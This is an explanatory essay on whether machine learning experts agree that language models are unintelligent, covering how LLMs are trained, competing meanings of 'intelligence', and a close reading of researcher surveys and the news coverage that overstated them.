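# Do machine learning experts agree that language models are not intelligent, and what do they mean by intelligence?

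## The claim and the separate questions it contains

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are a product of machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have argued about whether such programs are intelligent, and some cite experts to settle the question. One anonymous forum commenter wrote that people with decades in machine learning recognise that "there is no intelligence happening here", because "we don't understand intelligence", or at least not well enough to build one. The comment shows that people make this claim, but it is not good evidence of what experts think.

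Journalists have also published versions of the claim. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* reported the views of Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* repeated Pearl's earlier remark that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) has produced "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence".

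The forum version combines three claims: that experts agree, that LLMs are not intelligent, and that their lack of intelligence follows from our ignorance of how human intelligence works. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. The statement "Engineers agree that this machine cannot fly, because nobody understands how birds fly" has the same structure.

- The engineers might all agree and be wrong. The machine takes off the next morning, and its builder never needed to know anything about birds.
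- The machine might really be unable to fly, because its engine is too weak. The engineers are split over it, and birds have nothing to do with the matter.
- It might be true that nobody can build a flying machine without understanding birds. The machine could still fly, to the surprise of half the engineers, if its builder had worked out how birds do it.

So each part needs its own kind of evidence. To find out whether experts agree, one has to ask many of them the same clearly stated question. Their answers amount to a consensus only if they are nearly unanimous, so a majority is not enough. To assess the verdict, one needs a definition of intelligence and then facts about the models. The reason is a matter of logic, and whether it holds does not depend on how many experts accept the conclusion.

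### How developers make a language model

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. To train the network, developers first split a vast body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the basic training exercise in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). The network receives a passage with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If the passage says that a professor gave a student a lower grade than he..., "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program compares the output with the missing word, works out which weights contributed to the error, and adjusts them slightly.

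The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next word. The error falls from about 1.6 at *p* = 0.2 to about 0.5 at *p* = 0.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average error over an enormous number of passages. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights.

A network that has only been through this stage continues the text it is given. It is bad at conversation, since in an ordinary document a question may well be followed by another question. Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best, and the developers use these choices to make similar responses more likely. Much of a chatbot's helpful manner comes from this training, as do its refusals of dangerous requests.

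Human preferences are of limited use for teaching a model mathematics, because a person may prefer a wrong answer that reads well. A more recent method, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judge with an automatic check. The model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can verify, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests.

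The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a network that had gone through next-token training and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For each problem the network produced 16 attempts, with its working written out before the answer. A simple program rewarded correct final answers, and gave a further reward for putting the working in the right place. Nobody graded the working itself. The training procedure then scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

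*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where *r* is the reward for that attempt. Say that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The right ones then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and the procedure changes the weights so that text like the right attempts becomes more probable. A rare success on a hard problem gets a bigger push than a routine success on an easy one.

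By the company's own figures, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose over this training from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average of the human competitors. The written working grew much longer and came to include checks of earlier steps and switches to other approaches. The network had no further next-token training between the two measurements, so such training cannot explain the rise. It is harder to tell from these scores how far the rewards created new abilities and how far they brought out ones that the network had already absorbed from human text.

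The first model trained this way mixed English and Chinese in its working and wrote poorly on other subjects. For the finished model, DeepSeek added example conversations, more reinforcement learning and a round of preference training. An older DeepSeek model supplied the helpfulness preferences in that round, so what is called human feedback does not always come from people.

The last ingredients are extra computing power and tools, both used when someone runs the model. The model can spend more computing power on a problem by generating long working before it answers. Developers can also connect it to other software that runs a search or executes code and returns the result as text for the model to process. DeepSeek-R1 had the long working but no tools. Systems that use such connections to act with little human oversight are called agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report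 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, while those since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the next-token stage and from extra computing at the time of use.

These dates matter because many well-known verdicts are older than the methods. Pearl's remark comes from *The Book of Why* (2018), published a year after Google researchers described the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. TechRadar reprinted it in an article that also mentions GPT-6 Astra, a model from eight years later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system "trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Even the survey that asked researchers directly, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language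 Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), collected its answers between November 2024 and January 2025, when models trained on checkable tasks had only begun to appear. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) contrasts the old picture of LLMs as text predictors that get basic sums wrong with newer models that have helped to solve decades-old mathematical problems.

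An old criticism may still apply to newer models. Pearl objected in 2018 that deep learning has no grasp of cause and effect, and someone who agrees may think that newer training methods haven't changed this. Newer models also still use the transformer. But Pearl was not talking about the models of 2026, so anyone who quotes him against one needs to argue that his objection applies to that model too.

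### Four questions behind one word

The science journalist Ananya noted in 2024, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, that the artificial intelligence community has no consensus on what machine "intelligence" means. Much of the confusion comes from people using the word to ask four different questions.

The most modest question is whether a system is intelligent to some degree. By most accounts a cat is, though not to the degree that a person is. Some researchers reject any yes-or-no form of the question. One respondent to the survey by Højer and colleagues said that LLMs are more intelligent than any earlier system in their breadth of knowledge and command of language, but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent.

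Whether a system is at human level is a much more demanding question, and here the usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Headlines slide from one to the other with ease. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported a poll of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up LLMs was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, by which the article means systems that learn as well as people or better. That is a forecast about one route to human-level ability. A researcher could be among the 76% and think present models quite intelligent. Riley's essay suffered in a similar way. In the passage that Landymore quotes, Riley doubted that modelling language would create intelligence that "meets or surpasses our own", and the headline lost the comparison. (Riley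 does also deny that LLMs think, which is a stronger claim.)

Some academics answer yes to the human-level question. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) argue that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

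Another question is whether a language model understands what its sentences are about or only handles their form. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He thought most people would deny that the ant had made a picture of Churchill, since it knows nothing of Churchill or of drawing. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) applies the example to chatbots. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the ant produces its likeness once, by luck, while an LLM can go on to answer a hundred further questions about Churchill, which luck does not explain. The dispute is over whether anything short of understanding could explain it.

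The last question is whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it has any experience at all. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Liệu AI thực sự có 'ý thức'?* ("Is AI really conscious?"), describes intelligence as the ability to reach complex goals by flexible means and distinguishes it from consciousness. The two go together in people, but that does not mean they always must. On this view, a machine could be highly intelligent and feel nothing.

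Not every researcher separates these questions the way Seth does. When Højer and colleagues asked which criteria were relevant to the word "intelligence", 57% of respondents included understanding and 35% included consciousness. So about a third of respondents might not call a system without experience intelligent, however well it performed. An unexplained "no" from one of them cannot be counted together with a "no" from someone who thinks that LLMs reason badly.

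### What a system does and how it does it

People who agree on the question can still disagree about what would answer it. Some use a behavioural criterion, which is what a system can do, and others use a mechanistic one, which is how the system does it. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review gives an example that involves images rather than language. Researchers trained a network to tell malignant skin lesions from harmless ones, and it was highly accurate. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appeared often in the pictures of malignant lesions and not in the others. The network was good at diagnosis by the behavioural standard of that test, but a mechanistic assessment would take into account that it was partly detecting rulers.

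A better behavioural test, with the rulers cropped out, would also have exposed the trick. Many apparent disputes over principle are about whether the tests were hard enough. The two criteria lead to permanently different conclusions only when a system passes every test anyone can devise and does so by a process unlike ours.

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by behaviour, as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities, with strong performance in areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that engineers built LLMs to produce the outward signs of thought, so using those signs as the test is circular. This is a serious objection to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people mistake its conversation for a human's. It is a much weaker objection to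 counting a mathematical proof as evidence, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Salvaggio suggests that intelligence is an inner state that makes discernment possible, and applying that definition to a machine would require knowing a good deal about its internal workings. Ignorance of human intelligence could also begin to matter here, since anyone who demands a humanlike process needs some account of the human one.

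### Who counts as an expert

"Machine learning expert" has no fixed definition. The term could include everyone who publishes at the main machine learning conferences, but many of them work on images or optimisation and have never studied a language model. Researchers in natural language processing, the field of getting computers to handle language, know the models' linguistic behaviour in detail. Engineers at the companies that build the models see how they are trained and use them before the public does, but have a financial and reputational stake in the answer. Cognitive scientists may know less about training, but they study intelligence, and psychologists who study infants and animals have long experience of designing controls to detect right answers given for the wrong reasons.

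The result depends on which experts are asked. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, most senior researchers (about 77%) disagreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, while most students (about 56%) agreed. About 86% of computational linguists disagreed, while about 45% of cognitive scientists agreed. Some of these groups were small, and the respondents were volunteers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The forum commenter referred to people with decades in the field, who are among the more sceptical. Respondents who aimed to build intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent, perhaps because doing the work persuaded them or because they were already persuaded when they took it up.

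Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher whose book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) defends the intelligence of language models, puts "experts" in quotation marks in an essay for the Long Now Foundation and describes them as divided. The quotation marks have some justification. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Mitchell discuss whether AI researchers are the right people to forecast what AI will do to other professions. In the best-known failed forecast, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2016 that these networks would obviously outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. Hinton knew as much about neural networks as anyone, but the forecast also required knowing what radiologists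 do. Judging whether an LLM is intelligent likewise requires a view of what intelligence is as well as knowledge of the model, and a career in machine learning guarantees only knowledge of the model.

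## What 303 researchers said about intelligence and language models

Højer and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent. About 71% of those who answered disagreed and 29% agreed, a clear majority against but well short of a consensus. Most earlier surveys of AI researchers were about forecasts, such as when machines will reach human level or what effects they will have.

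### Who answered

The four researchers work at two universities in Copenhagen. They advertised the survey on Bluesky, LinkedIn and seven mailing lists for people in machine learning, neural networks, neuroscience, cognitive systems and computational linguistics. They also wrote to research groups they knew, mostly in natural language processing, computational social science and human-computer interaction. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues told volunteers on the survey's web page, *Perspectives on Intelligence*, that the form would take five to ten minutes. They said they were running the survey because papers rarely specify what "intelligence" means and researchers often talk past each other as a result.

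The survey had 303 complete responses by mid-January 2025. The largest groups of respondents came from natural language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Among the respondents, 240 worked or studied in academia, 59 worked in industry and 24 worked in government or non-profit organisations, with some in more than one sector. Most respondents worked in North-Western Europe or North America, so the results mainly concern Western academics. Engineers at the companies that build the largest models can have made up only a small part of the sample.

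Another 86 people started the form but did not finish it. Many of them stopped after the background questions, just as the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues suggest that even researchers interested enough to volunteer may find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence". That is plausible, though people also abandon online forms for other reasons. The dropouts do not weaken the main result much. If all 86 had answered "don't know", about 55% of everyone who started would still have denied that LLMs are intelligent.

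### What they counted as intelligence

To find out what respondents meant by intelligence, the researchers needed a list of possible criteria. They started with 72 definitions from psychology, dictionaries and AI research, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected in 2007. These were too many for a ten-minute survey, so the researchers looked for ideas that recurred in them and in other well-known works. They arrived at ten criteria and gave each a short working definition. They also added language understanding, creativity and consciousness, but let respondents use their own notion of those.

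Respondents ticked every criterion relevant to their use of the word "intelligence". In a later question, they ticked the criteria they thought current LLM-based systems lack.

| Criterion | Meaning given on the form | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Success with new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks | 83% | 55% |
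| Reasoning | Logical inference, deductive or of another kind | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Learning, understanding, or gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving specific problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions by a deliberate strategy | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Getting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
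| Language understanding | Respondent's own | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | Respondent's own | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | Reaching set objectives and optimising for specific tasks | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with environment | Being embedded in physical or virtual surroundings | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | Respondent's own | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

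Far more researchers chose the top three criteria than chose consciousness or embodiment. Most of them evidently use "intelligence" to mean a set of abilities, above all the ability to cope with what is new, and a majority do not consider consciousness or having a body relevant.

Højer and colleagues write that more than 80% of respondents agree that intelligence relies on generalization, adaptability and reasoning. That is true of each criterion separately but not of the three together, as one can work out from a correlation that they report. The φ coefficient measures how far two ticks go together. It is 0 if one tick gives no information about the other and 1 if people always tick both or neither. For generalization and adaptability it was 0.451, the highest value for any pair. If *p* and *q* are the shares of respondents who ticked each criterion, then

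share who ticked both = *pq* + φ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.86 and *q* = 0.83, this gives about 77%, which is the most that can have ticked all three. Since 17% did not tick reasoning, at least 60% must have ticked all three, which is still a lot of agreement about a word with 72 definitions.

Ticking "relevant" also didn't commit a respondent to thinking that a property is necessary for intelligence. A good voice, for example, is relevant to being a good teacher, but some good teachers have poor voices. So the 35% who ticked consciousness may not all think that a machine must be conscious to be intelligent, and the form gave them no way to say whether they did.

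The choice of criteria hardly varied with occupation, career stage or field. In the main analysis, the only exceptions were that postdocs (researchers on temporary posts after their doctorate) were less likely to tick embodiment, and students were less likely to tick interaction with the environment. Neither exception deserves much attention, because ten criteria and three ways of dividing up the respondents make thirty comparisons, and one or two of those would be expected to fall below the usual 5% threshold for significance by chance alone. But some fields had so few respondents that the analysis could have missed a real difference.

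Some respondents found the list too short, and thirty-five proposed further criteria, often social and emotional ones. Several wanted to add self-awareness or being alive. One proposed abstraction, meaning the ability to form a new concept from what a group of things have in common, and distinguished it from generalization. Others objected to the whole exercise. One wrote that the notion of intelligence had its origins in eugenics and racism. This respondent had ticked some boxes only "under duress" because the form required at least one.

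### The verdict on current and future systems

The question about current systems had four possible answers. Of the 300 people who answered it, 3% strongly agreed that the systems are intelligent, 27% agreed, 40% disagreed and 31% strongly disagreed. These figures add up to 101 because of rounding, which is also why Højer and colleagues report the total in favour as 29% and not 30%. (For example, 8 people and 80 people out of 300 round to 3% and 27%, but 88 out of 300 rounds to 29%.)

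About ten respondents strongly denied that language models are intelligent for each one who strongly affirmed it. But two-thirds chose one of the mild answers, which suggests that the models' lack of intelligence is less obvious to people who know the field than it is supposed to be.

Højer and colleagues then asked respondents whether, if current systems did not meet their criteria for intelligence, future systems based on similar technology would. Of the respondents, 7% strongly agreed, 33% agreed, 44% disagreed and 16% strongly disagreed. Total agreement rose from 29% to about 40%, and strong disagreement roughly halved. Højer and colleagues suggest that strong disagreement may have dropped because people expect better systems, or only because they are reluctant to commit themselves about the future. The question was also worded for people who think current systems fall short, so it is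 unclear how the other 29% were meant to answer. Even so, about 60% thought that similar technology would not produce intelligence, so most of the doubt was about the approach and not just about the products of 2024.

Respondents could also go through a list of animals and machines and tick each one they considered intelligent. Nearly everyone ticked human adults. Cats and ants got more ticks than any artificial system. LLM-based chatbots came next, ahead of every other kind of machine on the list and ahead of amoebas.

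The ranking shows how many researchers called each thing intelligent, not how intelligent they thought it was, so it doesn't mean that experts think ChatGPT is dumber than an ant. Fewer people would call a seahorse a fish than would call a trout one, but a seahorse is just as much a fish. A researcher who thought LLMs were far cleverer than ants could have ticked both, and the survey gave no way to record that one was cleverer than the other.

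Five-sixths of respondents had ticked reasoning as relevant to intelligence, and the form defined reasoning as logical inference. It is unlikely that everyone who called ants intelligent thinks ants do much logical inference. Many respondents probably did not check each case against their own criteria, or they used "intelligent" differently for animals and machines. Højer and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they assumed each person has one coherent notion of intelligence, and that this assumption may be false.

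Agents built on LLMs, which can act as well as talk, got slightly fewer ticks than plain chatbots. This is odd if intelligence is judged purely by behaviour, because an agent can presumably do whatever the chatbot inside it can. The gap may be too small to mean anything, or people who have watched an agent fail at a real task may be harder to impress.

### Tests, and what respondents think their colleagues believe

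When asked which existing tests measure intelligence, 62% said they did not believe any did. The most popular choice, at 37%, was generalization tests, which use material unlike a system's training data. One such test is François Chollet's ARC challenge, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Few chose the Turing test, IQ tests, professional exams, human rankings of model outputs, or average scores on large collections of test questions.

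Of the respondents, 71% deny that LLMs are intelligent and 62% think that no test measures intelligence. These figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents must hold both opinions, denying that LLMs are intelligent without believing that any available test could check this.

This is not a contradiction, because people can judge obvious cases without a test. But LLMs seem to be a less obvious case, where sensible people may disagree, given that 29% of these researchers' own colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. A judgement made without a test can still be right, but even many such judgements don't amount to a measurement that others can repeat.

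Højer and colleagues also asked respondents how widely others in their field share their notion of intelligence. About 45% thought that most colleagues, or at least more than half, would agree with them, 20% thought they were in the minority, and 35% were unsure. But more than 80% picked each of the top three criteria in the table, so people in the field seem to agree about the word more than they realise. Højer and colleagues had suspected something like this when they set up the project, and warned that authors may even change how they write papers because of a wrong impression of what other researchers believe.

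The question was about the meaning of "intelligence", not about LLMs, so it doesn't directly measure how widely respondents think their own verdict on LLMs is shared. But an expert who is unsure whether colleagues mean the same thing by "intelligence" has no basis for saying what all of them have concluded.

### Denying intelligence without naming the fault

Højer and colleagues attribute the scepticism partly to current systems' limited ability to generalize and reason. The percentages support this explanation somewhat, but less than one might expect.

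About 71% of respondents deny that LLMs are intelligent, and 59% say that LLMs lack reasoning. Even if everyone who says that LLMs lack reasoning also denies that they are intelligent, that leaves at least 12% of respondents, or some 35 to 40 people, who deny that LLMs are intelligent without saying that they lack reasoning.

The share of respondents who deny that LLMs are intelligent without naming reasoning as a fault could be as high as 41%. That would be the case if all of the 29% who call LLMs intelligent also ticked reasoning as lacking, which is a possible opinion, since a person can be clever but illogical. Only 30% of respondents would then both deny intelligence and name reasoning as a fault. So between 42% and 83% of the deniers ticked reasoning, which makes it a common complaint among them but not a universal one.

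The others may have been thinking of planning, which 58% of respondents found lacking, or of adaptability or generalization, which 55% and 54% found lacking. Consciousness was the criterion most often found lacking, at 63%, and it may have been decisive for some of them. However, only 35% counted consciousness as relevant to intelligence, and since 35 and 63 add up to less than 100, the two groups need not overlap. The published totals only set limits on how many of the people who denied that language models are intelligent found each criterion lacking. Cross-tabulating the answers person by person would give the actual numbers.

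An empty box in the "lacking" column is hard to interpret. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as something it lacks. Few of them can have believed that it has one. They probably skipped criteria they thought irrelevant, or ticked only the faults they thought important. An empty box for reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a respondent thinks LLMs reason well, and some of the 12% may think they reason badly.

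Only 36% ticked language understanding as something LLMs lack. This surprised Højer and colleagues, because many respondents came from language-processing fields, where numerous papers argue that the models rely on surface patterns and don't understand language. The other 64% didn't tick it, but that doesn't mean they think LLMs understand language.

"Lacking" is also ambiguous, because it can mean having none of something or too little of it. A respondent who thinks LLMs reason, but not well enough, would tick the same box as one who thinks they do not reason at all.

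### Seniority, field and research aims

About 56% of students and about 48% of postdocs called current systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers said they were not. The groups had picked much the same criteria, so the disagreement does not seem to come from different ideas of which abilities matter. They must have judged the models differently or applied different standards. Senior researchers may have seen earlier waves of enthusiasm come to nothing, or students may have used the systems more. The survey had no question that could separate these explanations.

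The figures for students and postdocs look high next to an overall result of 29%. Among seniors, 23% considered LLMs intelligent. If everyone else except students and postdocs was about as sceptical, then students and postdocs together made up only about a fifth of the sample, or some 60 people. Højer and colleagues do not state in the text how many there were. If 30 of them were students, then 56% would be 17 people, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. It is reasonably safe to say that younger researchers in this sample were less sceptical than their seniors, but there were probably too few students to conclude that most students of the subject consider LLMs intelligent.

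The figure for senior researchers is the closest thing to evidence for the claim about people with decades in the field. It is imperfect because respondents chose "senior" to describe their post and did not give their years of experience. Nearly one in four senior researchers also disagreed with the rest.

Differences between fields were somewhat larger. Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with about 86% against. Højer and colleagues also put researchers who gave artificial intelligence as their field among the most sceptical, but at 73% against, they were only two points above the figure for all respondents. Among the larger groups, cognitive scientists and computational social scientists were the least sceptical, with about 45% in favour. Human-computer interaction was the only field with a majority in favour, at about 60%, but that was presumably five of just eight respondents.

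Højer and colleagues give no percentage in the text for machine learning researchers alone, who are the experts the popular claim is about. Most of them denied that language models are intelligent, since the survey found a majority against in every field except human-computer interaction. But the text doesn't give enough numbers to work out whether that majority was 55% or 85%.

Respondents' views also varied with their research aims. They could choose several aims, and 72.5% chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1% making practically useful technology, and 21.8% documenting or criticising how technology and society affect each other. Only 16.2%, or about 48 people, aimed to create technology that would meet their own notion of intelligence. This group was more likely to call current systems intelligent and more hopeful about future ones. Those who aimed to document or criticise how technology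 and society affect each other tended towards the opposite views and were more likely to disagree strongly.

Both effects are modest. Højer and colleagues measure them with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two answers are unrelated, to 1, when one determines the other. For current systems, it was 0.208 for researchers who want to build intelligence and 0.248 for those concerned with society. If wishful thinking might explain the first group's answers, it might also explain the second's, since their work may look more urgent if the industry's products aren't really intelligent, but we can't tell from this which group is right.

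Researchers working in the field called artificial intelligence were a little more sceptical than average that language models are intelligent, while those trying to create an intelligent machine were less sceptical. In a newspaper, "an AI researcher" could refer to either group.

### How far the results reach

The 300 people who answered the main question were volunteers who had seen an announcement, and nobody knows how many others saw it and ignored it. If they had been a random sample of researchers, the usual margin of error would be about five points, and the share who call LLMs intelligent would lie between roughly 24% and 34%. In *Survey*, a message to a neuroscience mailing list, Heinrich used the title "What do we even mean by 'intelligence', and does it apply to ChatGPT?" That title might attract people who are tired of hearing chatbots called intelligent, as well as enthusiasts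 who want to defend them. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have drawn people with more than the usual interest in intelligence, in which case even the 16.2% who aim to create it may be an overestimate.

Such a bias would have to be very strong to hide a consensus that LLMs are not intelligent. In the sample, 29% said that LLMs are intelligent and 71% denied it, a ratio of about 0.41. If only 5% of all researchers considered LLMs intelligent, the ratio would be about 0.05, and the believers would have to be nearly eight times as likely to respond as the deniers to produce the survey's result, which is hard to believe. If researchers were evenly split, the deniers would need to be only about two and a half times as likely to respond, which is possible for an optional survey with a provocative title. The survey is therefore good evidence that there was no consensus among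 the kinds of researcher it reached, and weaker evidence that most of them denied that LLMs are intelligent.

The question may also have made opinions look firmer than they were, because it had no "unsure" option, which one respondent complained about. Højer and colleagues defend the yes-or-no approach on the grounds that ranking minds by degree of intelligence is also contentious, since there may be different kinds of cognition that can't be ranked on a single scale. But when they offered "unsure" in the question about colleagues' opinions, 35% chose it. If half as many had chosen it in the main question, drawn proportionally from both mild answers, the share who denied intelligence would have fallen to about 60%.

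That calculation is only an illustration, and the answers of people who strongly disagreed would hardly have changed. A more basic problem is that the 71%, even if exactly right, would not support the "because" in the popular claim. The researchers did not ask respondents why they answered as they did, or whether anyone understands how human intelligence works. A respondent who thinks that nothing can be built until it is understood could have said so only in the comment box. None of the thirteen criteria requires a system to work the way a brain does.

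The answers are also about the systems of late 2024. The publications listed on Højer's website as of February 2026 include no repeat of the survey, so there is no later figure from the same question to compare. The closest substitute is the respondents' predictions at the time, when about 40% expected similar later systems to count as intelligent and 60% expected them not to. Some in either group may since have changed their minds.

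## Surveys that asked about understanding, general intelligence or experience

Højer and colleagues asked researchers directly whether current language models are intelligent. People trying to prove that experts agree cite surveys on related questions more often than this one. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked people in natural language processing (NLP) whether a language model could understand language. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research, and one of many questions was whether current methods would lead to AGI. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked whether AI systems have experiences. AI Impacts collected forecasts of human-level AI in its 2023 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, as did the Forecasting Research Institute in *Experts and Superforecasters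 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022; 327 active NLP authors | Could some text-only model, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense"? | 51% yes, 49% no | Whether any existing model was intelligent |
| AAAI | Report of March 2025; 475 people in all, probably far fewer for this question | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | How intelligent systems below AGI are |
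| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024; 582 researchers with papers at leading AI venues | How probable is it that AI systems have subjective experience? | Median 1% in 2024, 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 | Whether a system without experience can be intelligent |
| AI Impacts | October 2023; 2,778 AI researchers | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 | Whether less capable machines are intelligent |
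| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026; a standing panel of experts | Will AGI exist before 2100, and if so, when? | Median 80% chance; if it does, median year 2050 | Whether less capable machines are intelligent |

No row contains an answer to whether the LLMs of its day were intelligent.

### Whether a text-only model could understand language

Michael and colleagues received 480 complete responses to the NLP Community Metasurvey. They report results for the 327 respondents who had written at least two papers for the main computational linguistics venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that condition. Of the 327, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and Asian researchers were underrepresented. The margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about five points, so the 51%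 to 49% result is too close to show which side had the majority.

The survey's statement was easy to accept because it required only that some text-only model, perhaps one that nobody had built yet, could understand language in some non-trivial sense. A respondent could agree and still think that GPT-3 understood nothing. About half of the respondents who took a side rejected the statement, which committed them to the stronger view that no text-only model, however large, would ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

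Agreement rose to 67% when the hypothetical model could also learn from images, sensors and controlling a body. So at least roughly 16% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could not understand language but that one with wider training could. They objected to training on text alone, not to neural networks as such. This objection applies less to recent chatbots, many of which have also learned from images.

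Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the community should use it. Two researchers who agreed about what models can do may therefore have given opposite answers. Many respondents complained that the lack of a definition made the questions harder, although only 3–5% rejected any of them as ill-posed.

The researchers also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. Their guesses averaged 49%, which was almost exactly right, so NLP researchers knew that their field was divided on whether language models could understand language. Michael and colleagues concluded that it wasn't safe to assume either view without saying so when addressing the field. The survey closed months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so respondents could not judge the systems that most people now mean by "AI".

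### Whether current methods will lead to AGI

For the AAAI report, 24 experienced researchers worked on 17 topics between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. They also surveyed the association's wider community and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, while about 20% were students. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, in the wording quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

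The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with a physical body). Nearly every percentage in the chapter on ethics and safety matches a whole number of people out of 160 (58.75%, for example, is 94 out of 160), which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar share of the sample answered the AGI questions, that would be about 150 to 260 people, of whom about 110 to 200 doubted that scaling would work.

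People tend to answer questions on topics they care about, so the respondents may not be typical. If they were, even 150 answers would be enough to show a clear majority. Among those who chose embodied AI, 74% said the topic was relevant to their own research and 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. AAAI warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. The direction of the bias is harder to judge for AGI, because the topic attracts both people who expect AGI soon and people who are tired of hearing about it.

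### How a doubt about scaling became a "dead end"

The headline that "scientists agree" current models are a "dead end" came from this one question. Live Science applied the 76% to all 475 respondents and replaced the question's phrase "current AI approaches" with "large language models". The Decoder made the same substitution in its headline. The substitution distorts the result less than it appears to, because anyone who doubts that scaling up all current approaches will produce AGI should also doubt that scaling up one of them will.

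The change from "unlikely" to "dead end" is more serious, because an approach can fall short of its goal and still make most of the progress towards it. Live Science itself reported that respondents considered reasoning models, which are LLMs that spend more computing power on each query, part of an exciting way forward. It attributed to "the survey experts" the view that the basic architecture of current models is at fault, but the only person it quoted for this was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report. It also reported that some respondents took the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released the model that August.

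Live Science also reported that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI don't match reality. Only 36% of the sample answered questions on that topic, according to *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI chapter with the underlying figures. The 79% is therefore about 135 people, or 28% of those surveyed.

Other outlets made the agreement look stronger in different ways:

- Gizmodo attributed the doubts to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers who thought the field was pursuing AGI in the wrong way. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents.
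- Futurism called the 76% "overwhelming" and the findings a "resounding rebuff" to the industry.
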